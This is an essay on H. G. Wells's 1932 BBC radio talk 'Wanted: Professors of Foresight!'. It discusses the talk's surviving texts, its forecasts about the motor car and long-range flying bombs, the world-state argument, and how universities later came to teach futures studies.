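# H. G. Wells's 1932 BBC talk "Wanted: Professors of Foresight!"

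## The broadcast of November 1932 and the texts that survive

"Wanted: Professors of Foresight!" is the usual title of a short radio talk that the English novelist H. G. Wells gave on the BBC in November 1932. Wells complained that thousands of professors studied the past while nobody anywhere worked full time on how new inventions would affect society. He wanted universities to appoint professors of foresight, who would study these effects early enough for society to prepare, and then to set up whole departments of foresight. His two main examples were the motor car, which had caught Britain unprepared, and a long-range flying bomb that nobody had built yet.

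Herbert George Wells (1866–1946) studied biology at the Royal College of Science in London from 1884 to 1887 and, according to Imperial College's *H.G Wells*, failed his final exams. He taught science for some years before *The Time Machine* and *The War of the Worlds* made him famous. In January 1902, in a lecture at the Royal Institution called *The Discovery of the Future*, he argued that people could come to know the future, and contrasted minds that judge things by what has happened with minds that judge them by what will happen. By 1932 he was also campaigning for a world state, a single global political order, which he thought was the only alternative to a permanent danger of war. The Otago Daily Times (1932) reported in May that he had told students that civilisation was "visibly collapsing" and that the social sciences were struggling to catch up with the collapse.

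### How Wells came to the microphone

Wells did not think much of radio at first. *Wells on Radio* (Southland Times, April 1927) summarised his Daily Express article, which ranked the future of broadcasting with that of crossword puzzles and Oxford trousers and called it "very trivial". He objected to impartial, kindly, non-controversial talk from a loudspeaker, and would have preferred a home machine that recorded the day's news, sent out by someone who knew the job.

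Hilda Matheson, the BBC's Director of Talks, wrote to him repeatedly to change his mind. The Independent's *Revealing HG Wells archive letters made available* is based on the letters, which the BBC later put online. The BBC once offered him a wireless set so that he could get used to the medium, but he declined it. In June 1929 Matheson offered him half an hour on 5 or 10 July, told him that there was "a breath of greater freedom in the wind", and promised that he would enjoy talking to some 12 million people in Britain and tens of millions more in Europe. Five days later she thanked him for agreeing. The talk was to be about world peace and based on an address he had given at the Reichstag in Berlin that April. Matheson asked him to be constructive, and reminded him that the BBC was supposed to confine controversy about religion, industry and politics to discussions and debates. She also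 asked Dame Rachel Crowdy to dine with him at the Savoy Grill beforehand, to put him at his ease.

He kept to that brief rather loosely. Dominion's *Fears of Another War* (1929), a London report of 11 July, says he told listeners that the world was drifting fast towards another great war, that the League of Nations had become a mere debating society, and that there could be only one world state. Vernon Bartlett, who ran the League's London office, felt compelled to answer him in his own broadcast. The BBC was not deterred, and by October the Radio Times (1929) was announcing Wells again, in a series that had already featured Bernard Shaw and the Dean of St Paul's.

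Wells also seems to have come to like radio. According to a story in Radio Record's *H. G. Wells Broadcasts* (1931), he was so struck by the thought of being heard in a railway signal box that he carefully revised his notes on the train to London. He became a regular broadcaster over the 1930s and 1940s, and Open Culture's *H.G. Wells’ 1930s Radio Broadcasts* (2010) says he was free to range widely, from world politics to the history of the printing press.

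### The programme and its date

The BBC began daily broadcasting on 14 November 1922, so its tenth anniversary fell in mid-November 1932. Wells's talk was part of a programme of "sound pictures" about how methods of communication had developed over those ten years.

The talk was most likely broadcast on Saturday 19 November. TVRDb (1932), an online database of old broadcasting schedules, lists "Communications, 1922-1932" on the BBC National Programme at 9.50 that evening, followed by dance bands at 10.45. The entry does not name Wells, so the link depends on the title, which closely matches that of a recording in the BBC's *HG Wells* archive collection, "Communications 1922-1932 - HG Wells". The main Reuters report of the talk is dated 22 November, but that is probably the day Reuters sent it out. For that evening, a Tuesday, TVRDb lists a talk on how the mind works, an item on the Printers'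 Pension Corporation and an act of a Smetana opera, but nothing on communications. The BBC's own programme records or its weekly magazine, The Listener, would be better evidence than a third-party schedule, but the 19th fits everything else and falls five days after the anniversary.

### What Wells told his listeners

The Rotorua Morning Post's *Is It War?* (1933) is the fullest newspaper text and the best guide to the order in which he spoke. Wells began with his student days, half a century earlier, when people already talked of the "abolition of distance" because of the telegraph, the steamship and the railway. He used the phrase to mean that fast transport and telecommunication put everyone within reach of everyone else, for good or harm. Soon, he said, the whole earth would be a few days' journey round, and within fifty years everybody would be "on call next door". Yet people had hardly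 begun to think about what to do with this power. There were thousands of professors and hundreds of thousands of students of history, but not one full-time student of the consequences of inventions. The motor car had shown the harm this neglect could do, and he called for whole faculties and departments of foresight. He warned that people who could reach their friends anywhere could reach their supposed enemies just as easily, and before very long would be able to send explosives, gas or fire through the air to any chosen spot. Calling himself an amateur in the absence of professors, he concluded that either humanity would make one world state, with one money, one police and one language, or everyone would have to live with "the knife of the stranger always at our throats". Distance had kept people ignorant and their lives narrow, but it had also protected them, and that protection was now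 gone. He ended by asking whether there would be no foresight until the bombs began to fall.

The sources disagree on whether he said all this before or after the sound pictures. The Rotorua paper called the talk an introduction to the programme. Dominion's *Grim Warning* (1933), the long Reuters report, has the talk following the programme, and the modern organisation Foresight International also puts it at the end. Wells's wording suggests that it came at the end. He offered to draw "a plain conclusion from to-night's audition", and "audition" in its older sense means a hearing, or something heard, so his listeners had probably already heard the sound pictures. He also said that one of the evening's two lessons, the new speed and reach of war, had "only been hinted at", which makes most sense if the hints had come in the sound pictures.

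If Wells did speak last, his talk was probably a short ending to a long feature. The Rotorua article runs to 1,092 words, a little of it written by the newspaper. Reading it aloud at an ordinary pace would take about eight minutes of the 55-minute slot.

### The surviving texts

The recording should settle any question about the talk's wording. According to Open Culture, it is one of nine that the BBC had put online by November 2010, alongside Wells's letters. The bookseller AbeBooks describes a CD of all his surviving BBC broadcasts, the earliest from 1931. So no recording survives of his 1929 attack on the League, and the foresight talk is among the earlier of his BBC broadcasts that can still be heard.

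Most modern readers will meet the talk through copies such as the one that Foresight International offers as Wells's *Wanted – Professors of Foresight* (1932). Newspapers of the time show which parts of the talk spread. Four New Zealand papers carried versions of it. The first was Poverty Bay Herald's *World's Alternatives* (1932), a paragraph from London dated 23 November and printed a week later. Longer versions followed in January 1933, in the Rotorua paper on the 4th, the Dominion on the 7th, and the Evening Post (1933) on the 14th, where it appeared in a column of extracts from speeches and letters. The Reuters report took 46 days to get from London into the Dominion, presumably by sea mail.

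| Newspaper | Professors of history | Motor car | Call for departments of foresight | Flying weapon | World state or danger | Closing question about bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty Bay Herald, 30 Nov 1932 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rotorua Morning Post, 4 Jan 1933 | yes | yes, at length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dominion, 7 Jan 1933 | no | yes, shortened | yes | yes | yes | no |
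| Evening Post, 14 Jan 1933 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |

The Dominion and the Evening Post evidently both worked from one agency text that somebody had already cut and rearranged. Both open with the need to organise foresight against enemies, move on to the flying weapon and the world state, and only then return to the history of distance, which Wells had told first. Both also shorten the same sentences in the same way. In the Rotorua text, Wells warned of the stranger's voice in our ears, the stranger's eyes in our homes and the stranger's knife at our throats, but these two papers print only the knife. The Evening Post evidently then cut the agency text again, since it prints a row of dots exactly where the Dominion mentions the motor car.

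The Rotorua text comes from a fuller source but is also incomplete. It lacks several sentences that the other two share, including Wells's charge that people were abolishing distance "heedlessly, recklessly" and behaving as if they had no need to adapt. It also lacks his remark, found only in the Dominion, that people had let the consequences of the motor car surprise them and had tried their remedies too late. But it alone has the comparison with professors of history, now the best-known part of the talk. The closing question about bombs has some outside support, since the Poverty Bay Herald had printed nearly the same question five weeks earlier. The Rotorua version is therefore the best of the four for quotation, with the Dominion as a supplement. Its printed order needs one correction, because the editor moved the passage about the flying weapon to the top of the article and marked in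 the body where Wells had reached it.

The origin of the title is uncertain. The recording has only the name of the programme. The Evening Post gave the message's title as "A Warning to Humanity". Foresight International uses "Wanted – Professors of Foresight", and the bibliography *Literature/1932/Wells* lists a 1987 reprint as "Wanted: Professors of Foresight!" None of the four newspapers used any form of the familiar title. It reads like a sub-editor's parody of a job advertisement and could plausibly have started in The Listener, which regularly printed BBC talks, but that is a guess. Wells may have written it himself.

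### A warning about war

The New Zealand editors treated Wells's warning as the news. The Rotorua paper's headline was "Is It War?", above a line about inventions "full of foreboding", and its article opened with the parcel of explosives. The Dominion used "Grim Warning", the Evening Post "Warning by Wells", and the Poverty Bay Herald "World's Alternatives". Only the Dominion mentioned foresight in its headings, in the third line, and its reporter wrote in the opening paragraph that Wells now wanted professors of it.

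"Is It War?" also slightly distorts Wells's question, which was "Is it peace?" He took it from the Second Book of Kings, where King Joram asks it of Jehu, who is driving furiously towards him in a chariot and then kills him. Wells compared the new communications rushing upon the world to Jehu. The allusion is ominous, but Wells left the question open and went on to say that peace would have to be foreseen and planned.

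Still, the editors had some grounds for stressing war, which takes up nearly half of the Rotorua text, including the whole ending. Wells plainly meant it to frighten people. But they neglected the newer part of the talk, its demand for university departments of foresight. Wells had been telling BBC listeners since July 1929 that only a world state could prevent another great war, but the Dominion's account of that first broadcast does not mention the departments. The cuts also changed their apparent purpose. The Evening Post left out the historians and the motor car, so its readers would have taken departments of foresight for a kind of peace institute. Readers of the Poverty Bay Herald would not have learned that Wells had mentioned universities at all. British papers may have treated the talk differently, since these four were all far from London and relied on copy sent from there.

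## The talk's two examples: the motor car and the flying bomb

Wells used the motor car to show the harm a lack of foresight had already done to Britain, and the flying bomb to show the harm it might do next. Listeners could check only the car example for themselves, by looking at the street outside. The bomb example led him to discuss a world state.

### What the car was "bound" to do

The Rotorua text, available in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, gives the argument about cars in full. Wells said somebody ought to have anticipated the car at the beginning of the century, because it was bound to come and to become cheap. It was then bound to change the roads, take passengers and goods from the railways, shift the population and congest the towns. It would also let a man commit a murder in Devonshire overnight and breakfast in London or Birmingham. Yet Britain had done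 nothing to its roads until they were choked or to adjust its railways until they were "overtaken and bankrupt", and its police still had not caught up with the "motor bandit".

The number of motor vehicles in Great Britain rose nearly sixteenfold between 1910 and 1930. The Minister of Transport told Parliament that there were an estimated 145,000 in 1910, an estimated 650,000 in 1920 and 2,287,326 in 1930 (Hansard, 1939).

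But "nothing" was an exaggeration. Three months before the talk, the trade magazine Commercial Motor wrote that the country had "transformed" its road system for motor traffic and was spending £60 million a year on it, though many roads were still only partly adapted. Wells also overstated the harm to the railways. None of the four big companies had gone bankrupt. According to Commercial Motor's *The Final Report of the Royal Commission* (1931), the recent Royal Commission on Transport found that the trade depression, above all in heavy industry, had hurt them more than the roads had. But the commissioners agreed with Wells that the railways had been slow to adapt. They saw practically no improvement in locomotive speed over eighty years, and noted that the companies had responded to road competition mainly by starting their own road services.

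Wells seems to have left out the car's worst effect, road deaths. Neither of the two longest newspaper texts of the talk mentions them, though both are cut. In Hansard (1929), a minister put the number of fatal street accidents in 1927 at 5,195. Hansard (1968) gives a rate of 3.2 road deaths per thousand vehicles for 1930, or about 7,300 deaths on that year's vehicle count, which is twenty a day. Parliament was not taking road deaths very seriously either. According to UK Parliament's *Look out in the blackout*, it abolished speed limits for cars in 1930, after the Transport Minister, Herbert Morrison, argued that no member of either House obeyed them.

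### What Wells had forecast in 1901

Wells could fairly say that people ought to have anticipated the car, because he had done so himself. In *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, Wells (1902) expected motor lorries run by large carrier companies, private cars able to cover three hundred miles in a day, and motor buses that would compete with suburban trains. He called this "fairly safe prophesying". He thought the bus companies, held up by horse traffic, would then build wide private roads for fast vehicles, and he described these roads much as we would describe motorways. They would keep the two directions apart, use bridges instead of level crossings, and be surfaced with good asphalt or, as he thought more likely, some entirely new material. He named London to Brighton as a likely early route, and imagined an Englishman of 1910 reading with surprise that America and Germany already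 had thousands of miles of such roads. He expected the railways to lose many passengers but keep heavy goods such as coal.

Wells based his forecast about cities on the assumption that people would never spend much more than an hour getting to work, so a city could spread only as far as they could travel in that time. On foot the limit was about four miles, and with horses seven or eight. A suburban service at thirty miles an hour would raise it to thirty miles, and he expected faster transport to push it past a hundred. Area grows with the square of the radius, so the land within reach would grow from about 50 square miles for walkers to more than 2,800 for the suburban service and more than 31,000 at a hundred miles. A Londoner of the year 2000 might therefore be able to live almost anywhere in England and Wales south of Nottingham and east of Exeter. The telephone would help, since a businessman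 could conduct business from his library.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Futures Studies* is generous in crediting this method with "uncanny precision" about the growth of cities over a hundred years. Wells got the direction right by working from causes. He admitted that he had earlier expected ever denser cities because he had simply projected London's past growth forward. But he also thought it fairly safe to put London's future population well over twenty million, and Greater London had about seven million people in 2000. He expected almost all the railway lines to survive for a century, but Britain closed roughly half its route mileage. He was most wrong about flying, which he doubted would ever seriously change transport, partly because it would make people sick and giddy.

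### Foresight or action?

So a forecast of the car's main effects existed thirty-one years before the talk, in a widely read book by a famous author. The government soon had something similar from its own advisers, a Royal Commission on Motor Cars that reported in 1906. According to Papers Past's *No Speed Limit for Motor Cars*, a magazine summary from that October, the commission pointed out that the number of cars had risen from 51,000 to 88,600 in sixteen months. The commissioners wanted main roads rebuilt for heavy motor traffic, with taxes on cars paying for the work. They also thought a suggestion to have specially trained constables for motor duty deserved attention, twenty-six years before Wells complained about the police.

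They also had an example of what would happen otherwise. Cunnane's *Royal conclusions* describes a haulage service that ran heavy vehicles on narrow iron tyres along six miles of road between Blackburn and Preston. In three months the vehicles did £9,000 worth of damage, and the council could not recover the cost. The haulage company's founder, by then editor of *Commercial Motor*, replied that a properly built road would have stood up to it.

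The new Liberal government, busy with old age pensions and other welfare measures, did nothing about the report until the Budget of 1909. That September an MP was already asking in Parliament about great highways that had become a public danger "through congestion of traffic" (Hansard, 1909). The government's response was a Road Board, which began work in 1910 and could either give money to local authorities or build new roads itself, as a minister explained (Hansard, 1910). It started very slowly. By the end of March 1911 the Board had received £862,640 and approved grants of £108,399, but had paid out only £8,420, while applications came to about £7.75 million (Hansard, 1911). Two decades later the Treasury was still keeping much of the money. According to the 1931 account in Commercial Motor, motorists paid £40 million a year in tax, of which only £20 million went into the Road Fund.

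Motorways took even longer to arrive, and Britain didn't open its first, near Preston, until 1958. *Preston Bypass*, a history of that road, lists a proposal for a London to Brighton motor road in 1906, a scheme for the north and west in 1923 and a second Brighton scheme in 1927, and says the government rejected them all out of hand. When an MP asked about the Brighton plan and foreign motorways, the Minister of Transport doubted that conditions abroad were similar enough for Britain to learn from them (Hansard, 1929). *Northern and Western Motorway*, on the enthusiasts' site Pathetic Motorways, blames the failure of the 1923 scheme on the government's lack of interest and the power of the railways.

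The failure on roads was mostly a failure to act. Ministers had been told about the problem but had other priorities, the Treasury disliked reserving taxes for one purpose, and the railways had a business to protect. A professor of foresight would not have removed any of these obstacles.

In Wells's defence, a minister who read *Anticipations* in 1901 had no good way to tell its sound forecasts from the bad ones, and it was one of many books about the future. Bowler (2019), in *H. G. Wells and the Uncertainties of Progress*, gives an awkward example from Wells's 1908 novel *The War in the Air*, which opens in a world transformed by Louis Brennan's gyroscopic monorail. Brennan's invention worked in tests but never came into use. A government that had followed Wells on monorails as well as motor roads would have wasted a good deal of money. People working on such questions full time might have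 given ministers better reasons for choosing between monorails and motor roads.

Wells complained in the talk that nobody had tried to anticipate the effects of the car. He said that people ought to have done so, and he used "bound to" for one effect after another. Bowler, a historian of science, takes the talk to be about the difficulty of prediction. In his account, Wells used the crowded roads of 1932 as evidence that nobody could easily have predicted what cheap cars would do. That reading doesn't fit the wording of the talk, though it fits much of Wells's career, including his change of mind about cities and his later admission that he had been far too pessimistic about aviation.

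Each version raises a problem for Wells's proposal. If the effects were as plain as he said, a novelist could work them out in his spare time and the country hardly needed a professor. But a professor might also have missed effects as obscure as Bowler suggests. To support his proposal, Wells needed an example of effects that people would miss without steady work. Road deaths may be the best one, but he did not use it. UK Parliament dates the national figures on road accidents only from 1926, when there were already well over a million vehicles. Someone studying the car's consequences full-time would surely have started counting deaths sooner.

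### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British researcher on technology and society, published what has become the standard objection to plans like Wells's. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) quotes his argument that society can still control a technology while it is young, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the harm is obvious, he argued, control has become "costly and slow" because people, firms and towns have arranged themselves around the technology, a process he called entrenchment.

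Wells's plan depends on overcoming the early half of the dilemma. He thought trained people could learn the consequences while change was still easy. The car partly supports him, since he and the 1906 commissioners saw early that the roads would not cope. But Collingridge's point is about knowing enough to act, which is a higher standard than guessing correctly. In 1906 a national network of motor roads would have been a huge bet on a machine that fewer than 90,000 people owned.

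Collingridge's own remedy was to make decisions that are easy to reverse, and he put much less faith in better prediction. As Genus and Stirling explain, he advised keeping several options open, preferring projects with low fixed costs, watching for mistakes throughout a technology's use, and avoiding any decision that cannot be taken in small steps. In Edwardian Britain, this would have favoured harder road surfaces and stronger bridges over a motorway to Brighton, because the surfaces and bridges would have been useful whatever happened to the car. Wells's professors could still have been useful under such a policy, but more for noticing errors early than for predicting the future.

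The later history of road deaths also shows that late control can work. Deaths reached 9,169 in 1940, during the blackout, and a peacetime peak of 7,985 in 1966. By then Parliament had a general 70 mph limit in place. It soon added drink-driving limits and, from 1983, made seat belts compulsory, while engineers improved roads and cars. In 2010 fewer than 2,000 people died, although the number of vehicles had grown 23-fold since 1926. Our World in Data now ranks British roads among the safest in the world. Britain did get control of an entrenched technology, but the process seems to have been "costly and slow", since it took most of a century and hundreds of thousands of people died in the meantime.

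### The air torpedo

Wells called his unmanned flying bomb the "air torpedo", and contrasted it with guns that reached only twenty miles or so and with bombers that had to fight their way to a target. He said the weapon was coming if people went on much longer without dealing with the problem of war. He gave no date, but did not think it would be "so very long".

| Weapon | First attack or successful long-range test | Range | Time after the talk |
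|---|---|---|---|
| V-1, a German pilotless jet aircraft | June 1944, attack on London | about 150 miles | 11½ years |
| V-2, a German ballistic rocket | September 1944, attacks on Paris and London | about 200 miles | nearly 12 years |
| R-7, a Soviet intercontinental missile | August 1957, test | about 3,700 miles in the test | nearly 25 years |

Wells predicted this type of weapon very well. Fighters and guns could shoot down a V-1, but nothing could stop a V-2 in flight, so the rocket also matched his contrast with bombers. Weapons that could hit "any chosen spot in the world" took longer to develop. The German weapons could hit London only from across the Channel or the North Sea, and were too inaccurate to aim at anything much smaller than a city. Distance still gave Americans real protection until the late 1950s.

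The forecast had precedents, however. A German gun had shelled Paris from about 75 miles away in 1918. American engineers had built a small pilotless bomber that same year, and the Royal Aircraft Establishment had tested another, the Larynx, in the late 1920s. Towards the end of 1932 the German army hired a twenty-year-old engineer, Wernher von Braun, to develop rockets. Wells was wrong to suggest that military people were simply continuing to rely on guns, since some of them had foreseen the air torpedo and were trying to build it.

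The flying bomb is a harder case for professors of foresight than the motor car. A British government that accepted a forecast about traffic could have improved the roads, but no British department could have stopped work on the bomb in Germany. An accurate forecast might just as well have encouraged Britain to build the weapon first.

Wells also failed to foresee that his air torpedo would carry a nuclear warhead, which turned the long-range missile into a threat to whole countries. He had put an atomic bomb into a novel, *The World Set Free*, in 1914, but in the surviving texts of the talk the air torpedo carries only explosives, gas or fire. With ordinary explosives, the weapon was terrible but limited. The V-1 and V-2 together killed just under 9,000 civilians in Britain, slightly fewer people than died on British roads in 1940 alone.

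### "On call next door"

Wells gave a firm date for only one of his forecasts. He said that within fifty years, or by 1982, everybody would be "on call next door", meaning that people would see and talk to distant friends as easily as they then sent a telegram.

Wells was about half right for rich countries. By 1982 a British subscriber could dial much of the world directly, but long calls were expensive and the caller could not see the other person. He was badly wrong about "everybody". In the early 1980s about three-quarters of the world's 600 million or so telephones were in nine countries, and most people in Africa and Asia had none. Cheap video calls arrived in the 2000s, and mobile phones reached most of the world's poor around the same time, so the forecast came true some twenty-five or thirty years late. Wells was better at predicting what a technology would allow than how long it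 would take to reach people without much money.

The delay matters for Wells's larger argument because he treated friendly contact over long distances and the ability to attack over them as arriving together, but the missile came first. By 1982 the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other's cities in about half an hour, while most of their citizens had never spoken to anyone from the other country.

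### The world state or the knife

Wells presented his conclusion as a plain inference from what his listeners had heard. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. Distance used to protect people from strangers who might want to harm them.
2. New means of communication and transport are abolishing distance.
3. So strangers will soon be able to harm one another anywhere and at short notice.
4. Only a single world state could reliably stop them from doing so.
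5. So people must either make a world state or live in constant danger.

The first three steps have held up well. Wells did not argue for the fourth in the talk, and his either-or depends on it.

Nobody has made a world state. The United Nations has no army, and its most powerful members can veto action against themselves. World war did come, seven years after the talk, and bombs did fall on London. But the great powers have not fought another world war since 1945, although their weapons can now reach anywhere. The usual explanation is nuclear deterrence. Wells had considered only how the abolition of distance helps the attacker, but long-range missiles also let the country attacked strike back, so neither side can expect to gain by starting a war.

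Arms control is another option between his two alternatives. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, while remaining separate states, agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These missiles were almost exactly what Wells meant by air torpedoes.

A defender of Wells can fairly reply that he said people without a world state would have to live "in fear and in danger of death", not that they would be constantly at war. Deterrence is a fairly exact case of that, since it works only while each side can kill the other's population. The 1987 treaty collapsed in 2019. Nor do eight decades without nuclear war prove that the danger is small. If, purely for illustration, the chance of such a war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for eighty years would be 0.99 to the power of 80, or about 45 per cent. Over two centuries it would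 fall to about 13 per cent.

On this reading, Wells's either-or still holds, but it proves less than he wanted. "Danger" could mean an annual risk anywhere from one in ten to one in a hundred thousand, and treaties, hotlines and more careful handling of weapons can greatly reduce a country's risk within that range. A world state would also have dangers, since its provinces could fight a civil war with the same missiles, and distance would not protect them either.

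Wells was soon recommending something in between. Papers Past's *Dangers to the World* reports a broadcast of January 1934 in which he called for international boards to manage trade and money, aviation, and health. The board for trade and money could begin with the United States and Soviet Russia, and he wanted the aviation board to police the air. Within fifteen years governments had set up the International Monetary Fund, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the World Health Organization, which handle many of the same matters but have far weaker powers, and none of them polices the air. Still, governments could carry out this plan a piece at a time, and he had not allowed for such a plan in the 1932 talk.

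Other critics object to the world state Wells had in mind. He did not say in the talk who would run it, but he was clearer elsewhere. Bowler writes that Wells "was no democrat" and expected an elite to bring the world state about. In his 1933 novel *The Shape of Things to Come*, that elite consists of airmen, who rebuild civilisation after a war has wrecked it. The people who control the most dangerous machines therefore also control the government, and nobody outside it is strong enough to resist them. Distance had protected people from their own rulers as well as from foreign enemies, because refugees could get beyond a tyrant's reach, but under a single world police they would have nowhere to go.

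Collingridge's advice to prefer reversible decisions applies especially here, since a bad world state might be the hardest mistake to undo. This does not rule out a democratic world federation with strong limits on its powers, which would avoid much of the objection. But Wells was asking his listeners to choose the world state because the alternative was living under the threat of being killed by strangers, and they could reasonably have asked who would have the power to kill them under a world state.

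## The call for professors and what universities did with it

Wells's request for professors was far smaller than his request for a world state. Any university with money for a salary could have appointed a professor of foresight in 1933. None seems to have done so until 1999, when Swinburne University of Technology in Melbourne gave someone almost exactly that title.

### The wording of the proposal

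Wells described the work in two different ways. In the Papers Past text, the "whole-time job" is estimating the consequences of any invention, which is work for a scholar. The faculties and departments, however, were to "anticipate and prepare for" the consequences of people living, in effect, so much closer together. This second description covers only the abolition of distance, but it adds the duty to prepare. Preparing for the motor car meant rebuilding roads and reorganising the police, which no professor has the power to do.

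Wells left most of the practical questions open. He did not say how a professor would estimate consequences, what the students would learn, who would pay for the work during the Depression, or whether anyone in government would have to listen. The last gap is the most serious, because ministers had received good advice about motor traffic in 1906 and set it aside.

Universities were also a slightly odd choice. According to Foresight International's *HG Wells, the World Brain and the Human Future*, Wells thought universities, like politicians and diplomats, fell short of what the world's problems required. Still, an eight-minute radio talk was too short to set out a syllabus and a budget.

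### The lecture of 1902

Wells had offered much more of a method thirty years earlier, in a lecture at the Royal Institution. Its American edition, *The Discovery of the Future* (1913), starts from geology. Although nobody had ever seen a living pterodactyl, geologists had worked out a great deal about the remote past by comparing odd-shaped stones and asking how they came to be there. Wells called this the "inductive past" and thought people could build up an inductive future too, if they studied present causes as persistently as geologists had studied fossils. He added that forecasting was the normal test of a science, since astronomers predict the movements of stars and chemists had predicted elements before finding them.

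The obvious objection was that people are less predictable than stars. Wells answered by comparing people to a cartload of sand. Anyone can predict roughly what shape the heap will have when the cart tips, even though nobody can predict where a particular grain will land, and he thought large numbers of people averaged out in a similar way. He saw a weakness in the comparison, because people, unlike grains of sand, can be persuaded to follow an exceptional one such as Napoleon. He replied partly by doubting that Napoleon had made much difference. For those who disagreed, he allowed that forecasters might have to make conditional predictions about what would follow if people acted in a certain way.

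Inventions are a harder case for Wells's sand argument than Napoleon. The motor car changed how nearly everybody moved, so it changed the shape of the whole heap, and averaging over more people does not cancel its effect. Wells's 1932 proposal avoids some of this difficulty because the professors would take the invention as given and work out what will follow from it. He had allowed for conditional forecasts of this kind in 1902.

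In 1902, Wells complained that "no first-class mind" had ever concentrated on the subject. He imagined what might happen if as many minds worked on the laws of social and political development as had worked on chemistry over the previous fifty years. He also wanted historians and economists to direct their work towards the future, but he did not ask for any posts or departments. The radio talk called for professors but left out his earlier method, and the proposal would have been stronger with both.

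In *Didactics of Futures Studies*, a 2010 article in the Journal of Futures Studies, Victor Tiberius traces the demand for a science of the future to the German economist Friedrich List, who called for one in the mid-nineteenth century, before Wells.

### Was nobody doing it?

William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, is the best candidate for a counterexample to Wells's claim. When Wells spoke, Ogburn was directing research for President Hoover's committee on social trends, which had almost finished *Recent Social Trends in the United States*. The two large volumes came out about six weeks later. Ogburn wrote the chapter on invention with the help of S. C. Gilfillan, who studied how inventions come about and had a particular interest in ships. They listed 150 social effects of radio alone.

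Wells's complaint fits Ogburn's theory of "cultural lag," a term he had introduced in 1922 for the delay between a change in machinery and the change in laws and customs that it requires. One of his examples was industrial accidents. Factory machines were injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but the states did not pass effective compensation laws until around 1910. Wells described the same kind of delay in British roads and police, without using the term.

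Wells may still have been strictly right, because the consequences of inventions were only part of Ogburn's job. He also taught sociology and worked on population, marriage and much else. His work on inventions also depended on a temporary committee. *When Did It Start?* (2019), an article on the origins of the foresight field, considers Ogburn's trends project as a possible beginning but rejects it because it never became an institution. But Wells's broader complaint that people had not even begun to think about the abolition of distance was unfair to Ogburn and Gilfillan, who had already done so.

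British readers also had plenty of forecasts, though these came from people with other jobs. From 1923 to 1931 the publisher Kegan Paul issued more than a hundred short books in a series called To-day and To-morrow, many of them on what science would do to some part of life. In the first, *Daedalus*, the Cambridge biochemist J. B. S. Haldane (1923) made fun of G. K. Chesterton for imagining hansom cabs still on the streets a century ahead, when one was in a museum within six years. He also felt he had to deal with Wells before going further, because "the very mention of the future suggests him". In 1930 Lord Birkenhead, a former Lord Chancellor, published *The World in 2030*, which forecast that scientific discoveries would change life at least as much in the next hundred years as in the last.

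These books help Wells's case more than they hurt it. Haldane was witty and often shrewd, but he had laboratory work to return to, and nobody had the job of checking ten years later which of these forecasts had failed, as a department could have done.

### How the talk came back

The people who developed futures studies after the Second World War do not seem to have been responding to Wells's broadcast. *When Did It Start?* reproduces the sociologist Wendell Bell's list of the dates that nine futurists had given for the beginning of their field, which range from the 1940s to 1963. The article chooses 1945, when the American air force began the research project that became the RAND Corporation. It credits Wells with proposing the field, but in his 1902 lecture.

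Interest in Wells as a founder of futures studies grew after the field was established. W. Warren Wagar, an American historian who had already written a book about Wells and the world state, published *H.G. Wells and the Genesis of Future Studies* (Wagar, 1983) in The Futurist, the magazine of the World Future Society. Four years later the society's journal, Futures Research Quarterly, reprinted the radio talk. The bibliography of Bell's textbook *Foundations of Futures Studies* lists the reprint as volume 3, number 1, spring 1987, pages 89 to 91. The same issue contained an article by Bell on whether the futures field was an art form or could become a science. Nothing in these references shows that Wagar suggested the reprint, though he would be a natural guess.

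The English futurist Richard Slaughter became Swinburne's professor of foresight. His organisation, Foresight International, features the talk on its website, commenting that the principle of foresight arguably matters even more now than it did nine decades ago.

The reprint also seems to have caused some confusion. Tiberius writes that Wells asked for professors of foresight "at the start of the twentieth century", and cites "Wells (1901 & 1987)". *Anticipations* was published in 1901 and the reprint in 1987, so the citation omits 1932, the year of the talk. Bell avoided this by printing both 1932 and 1987. The mistake makes Wells look more far-sighted than he was, because it dates his call about thirty years too early.

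The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction credits Wells with first popularising the term "foresight". English speakers had used the word since the Middle Ages, and Wells himself used it in passing in 1902, when he said that foresight "creeps into our politics". He contributed the title "Professor of Foresight" rather than the word itself.

### What universities created

Universities began to teach the subject about thirty-five years after the talk. Tiberius dates the first degree programmes to the 1960s, while *When Did It Start?* dates the discipline's emergence to the 1970s, with graduate programmes at the universities of Hawaii and Houston. The two dates may refer to different things, because single courses came before full degrees. Jim Dator, who later led the work in Hawaii, taught a single course at Virginia Tech in 1967. Houston's staff were unsure whether their programme began in 1974 or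 1975, and settled on 1974 because it first offered courses that year.

According to *Can I get a job as a futurist* (2016), Houston's slogan is "preparing professional futurists", and it also teaches people who want to bring more foresight to the organisations they already work for. Applicants most want to know whether they will find a job as a futurist. Wells had imagined that the salaries would come before the students.

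Swinburne came closest to Wells's wording. Slaughter was Foundation Professor of Foresight at its Australian Foresight Institute from 1999 to 2004, according to his *About the author*. "Foundation professor" is the Australian term for the first holder of a chair. In *Road testing a new model at the Australian Foresight Institute*, Slaughter (2004) recalls that the institute began after a member of the university's advisory board asked whether it had ever considered futures studies. In *The Making of a Futurist*, Slaughter (2004) adds that the Vice-Chancellor wanted an innovative project for the millennium. Slaughter had always expected a smaller university to take up the subject first, because he found that the big ones behaved as if they already knew everything.

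The institute also had to answer questions that Wells had left open, including who would pay and who would listen. Students paid 1,700 Australian dollars a unit, or about 21,000 for a three-year master's degree, and a charitable foundation paid for the main research project. Each unit took five full days. Classes had at most 25 students, mostly professionals between their late twenties and late fifties, some of whom took the course instead of an MBA. The institute aimed its work at organisations that already made strategic plans and found them dull. Slaughter chose the name "strategic foresight" partly because many people still did not understand what futures studies was.

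The institute's stated purposes were to help create "social foresight" in Australia, train practitioners, run courses, do research on methods, serve as a resource centre and become financially independent. These have little to do with the consequences of inventions, where a professor of the kind Wells wanted would have begun. Slaughter thought his field already paid too much attention to the outer world of trends and technology. In *Stumbling towards the light*, Slaughter (2021) looks back on his career and says its main theme was the importance of "human and cultural interiors", meaning people's values and ways of seeing the world.

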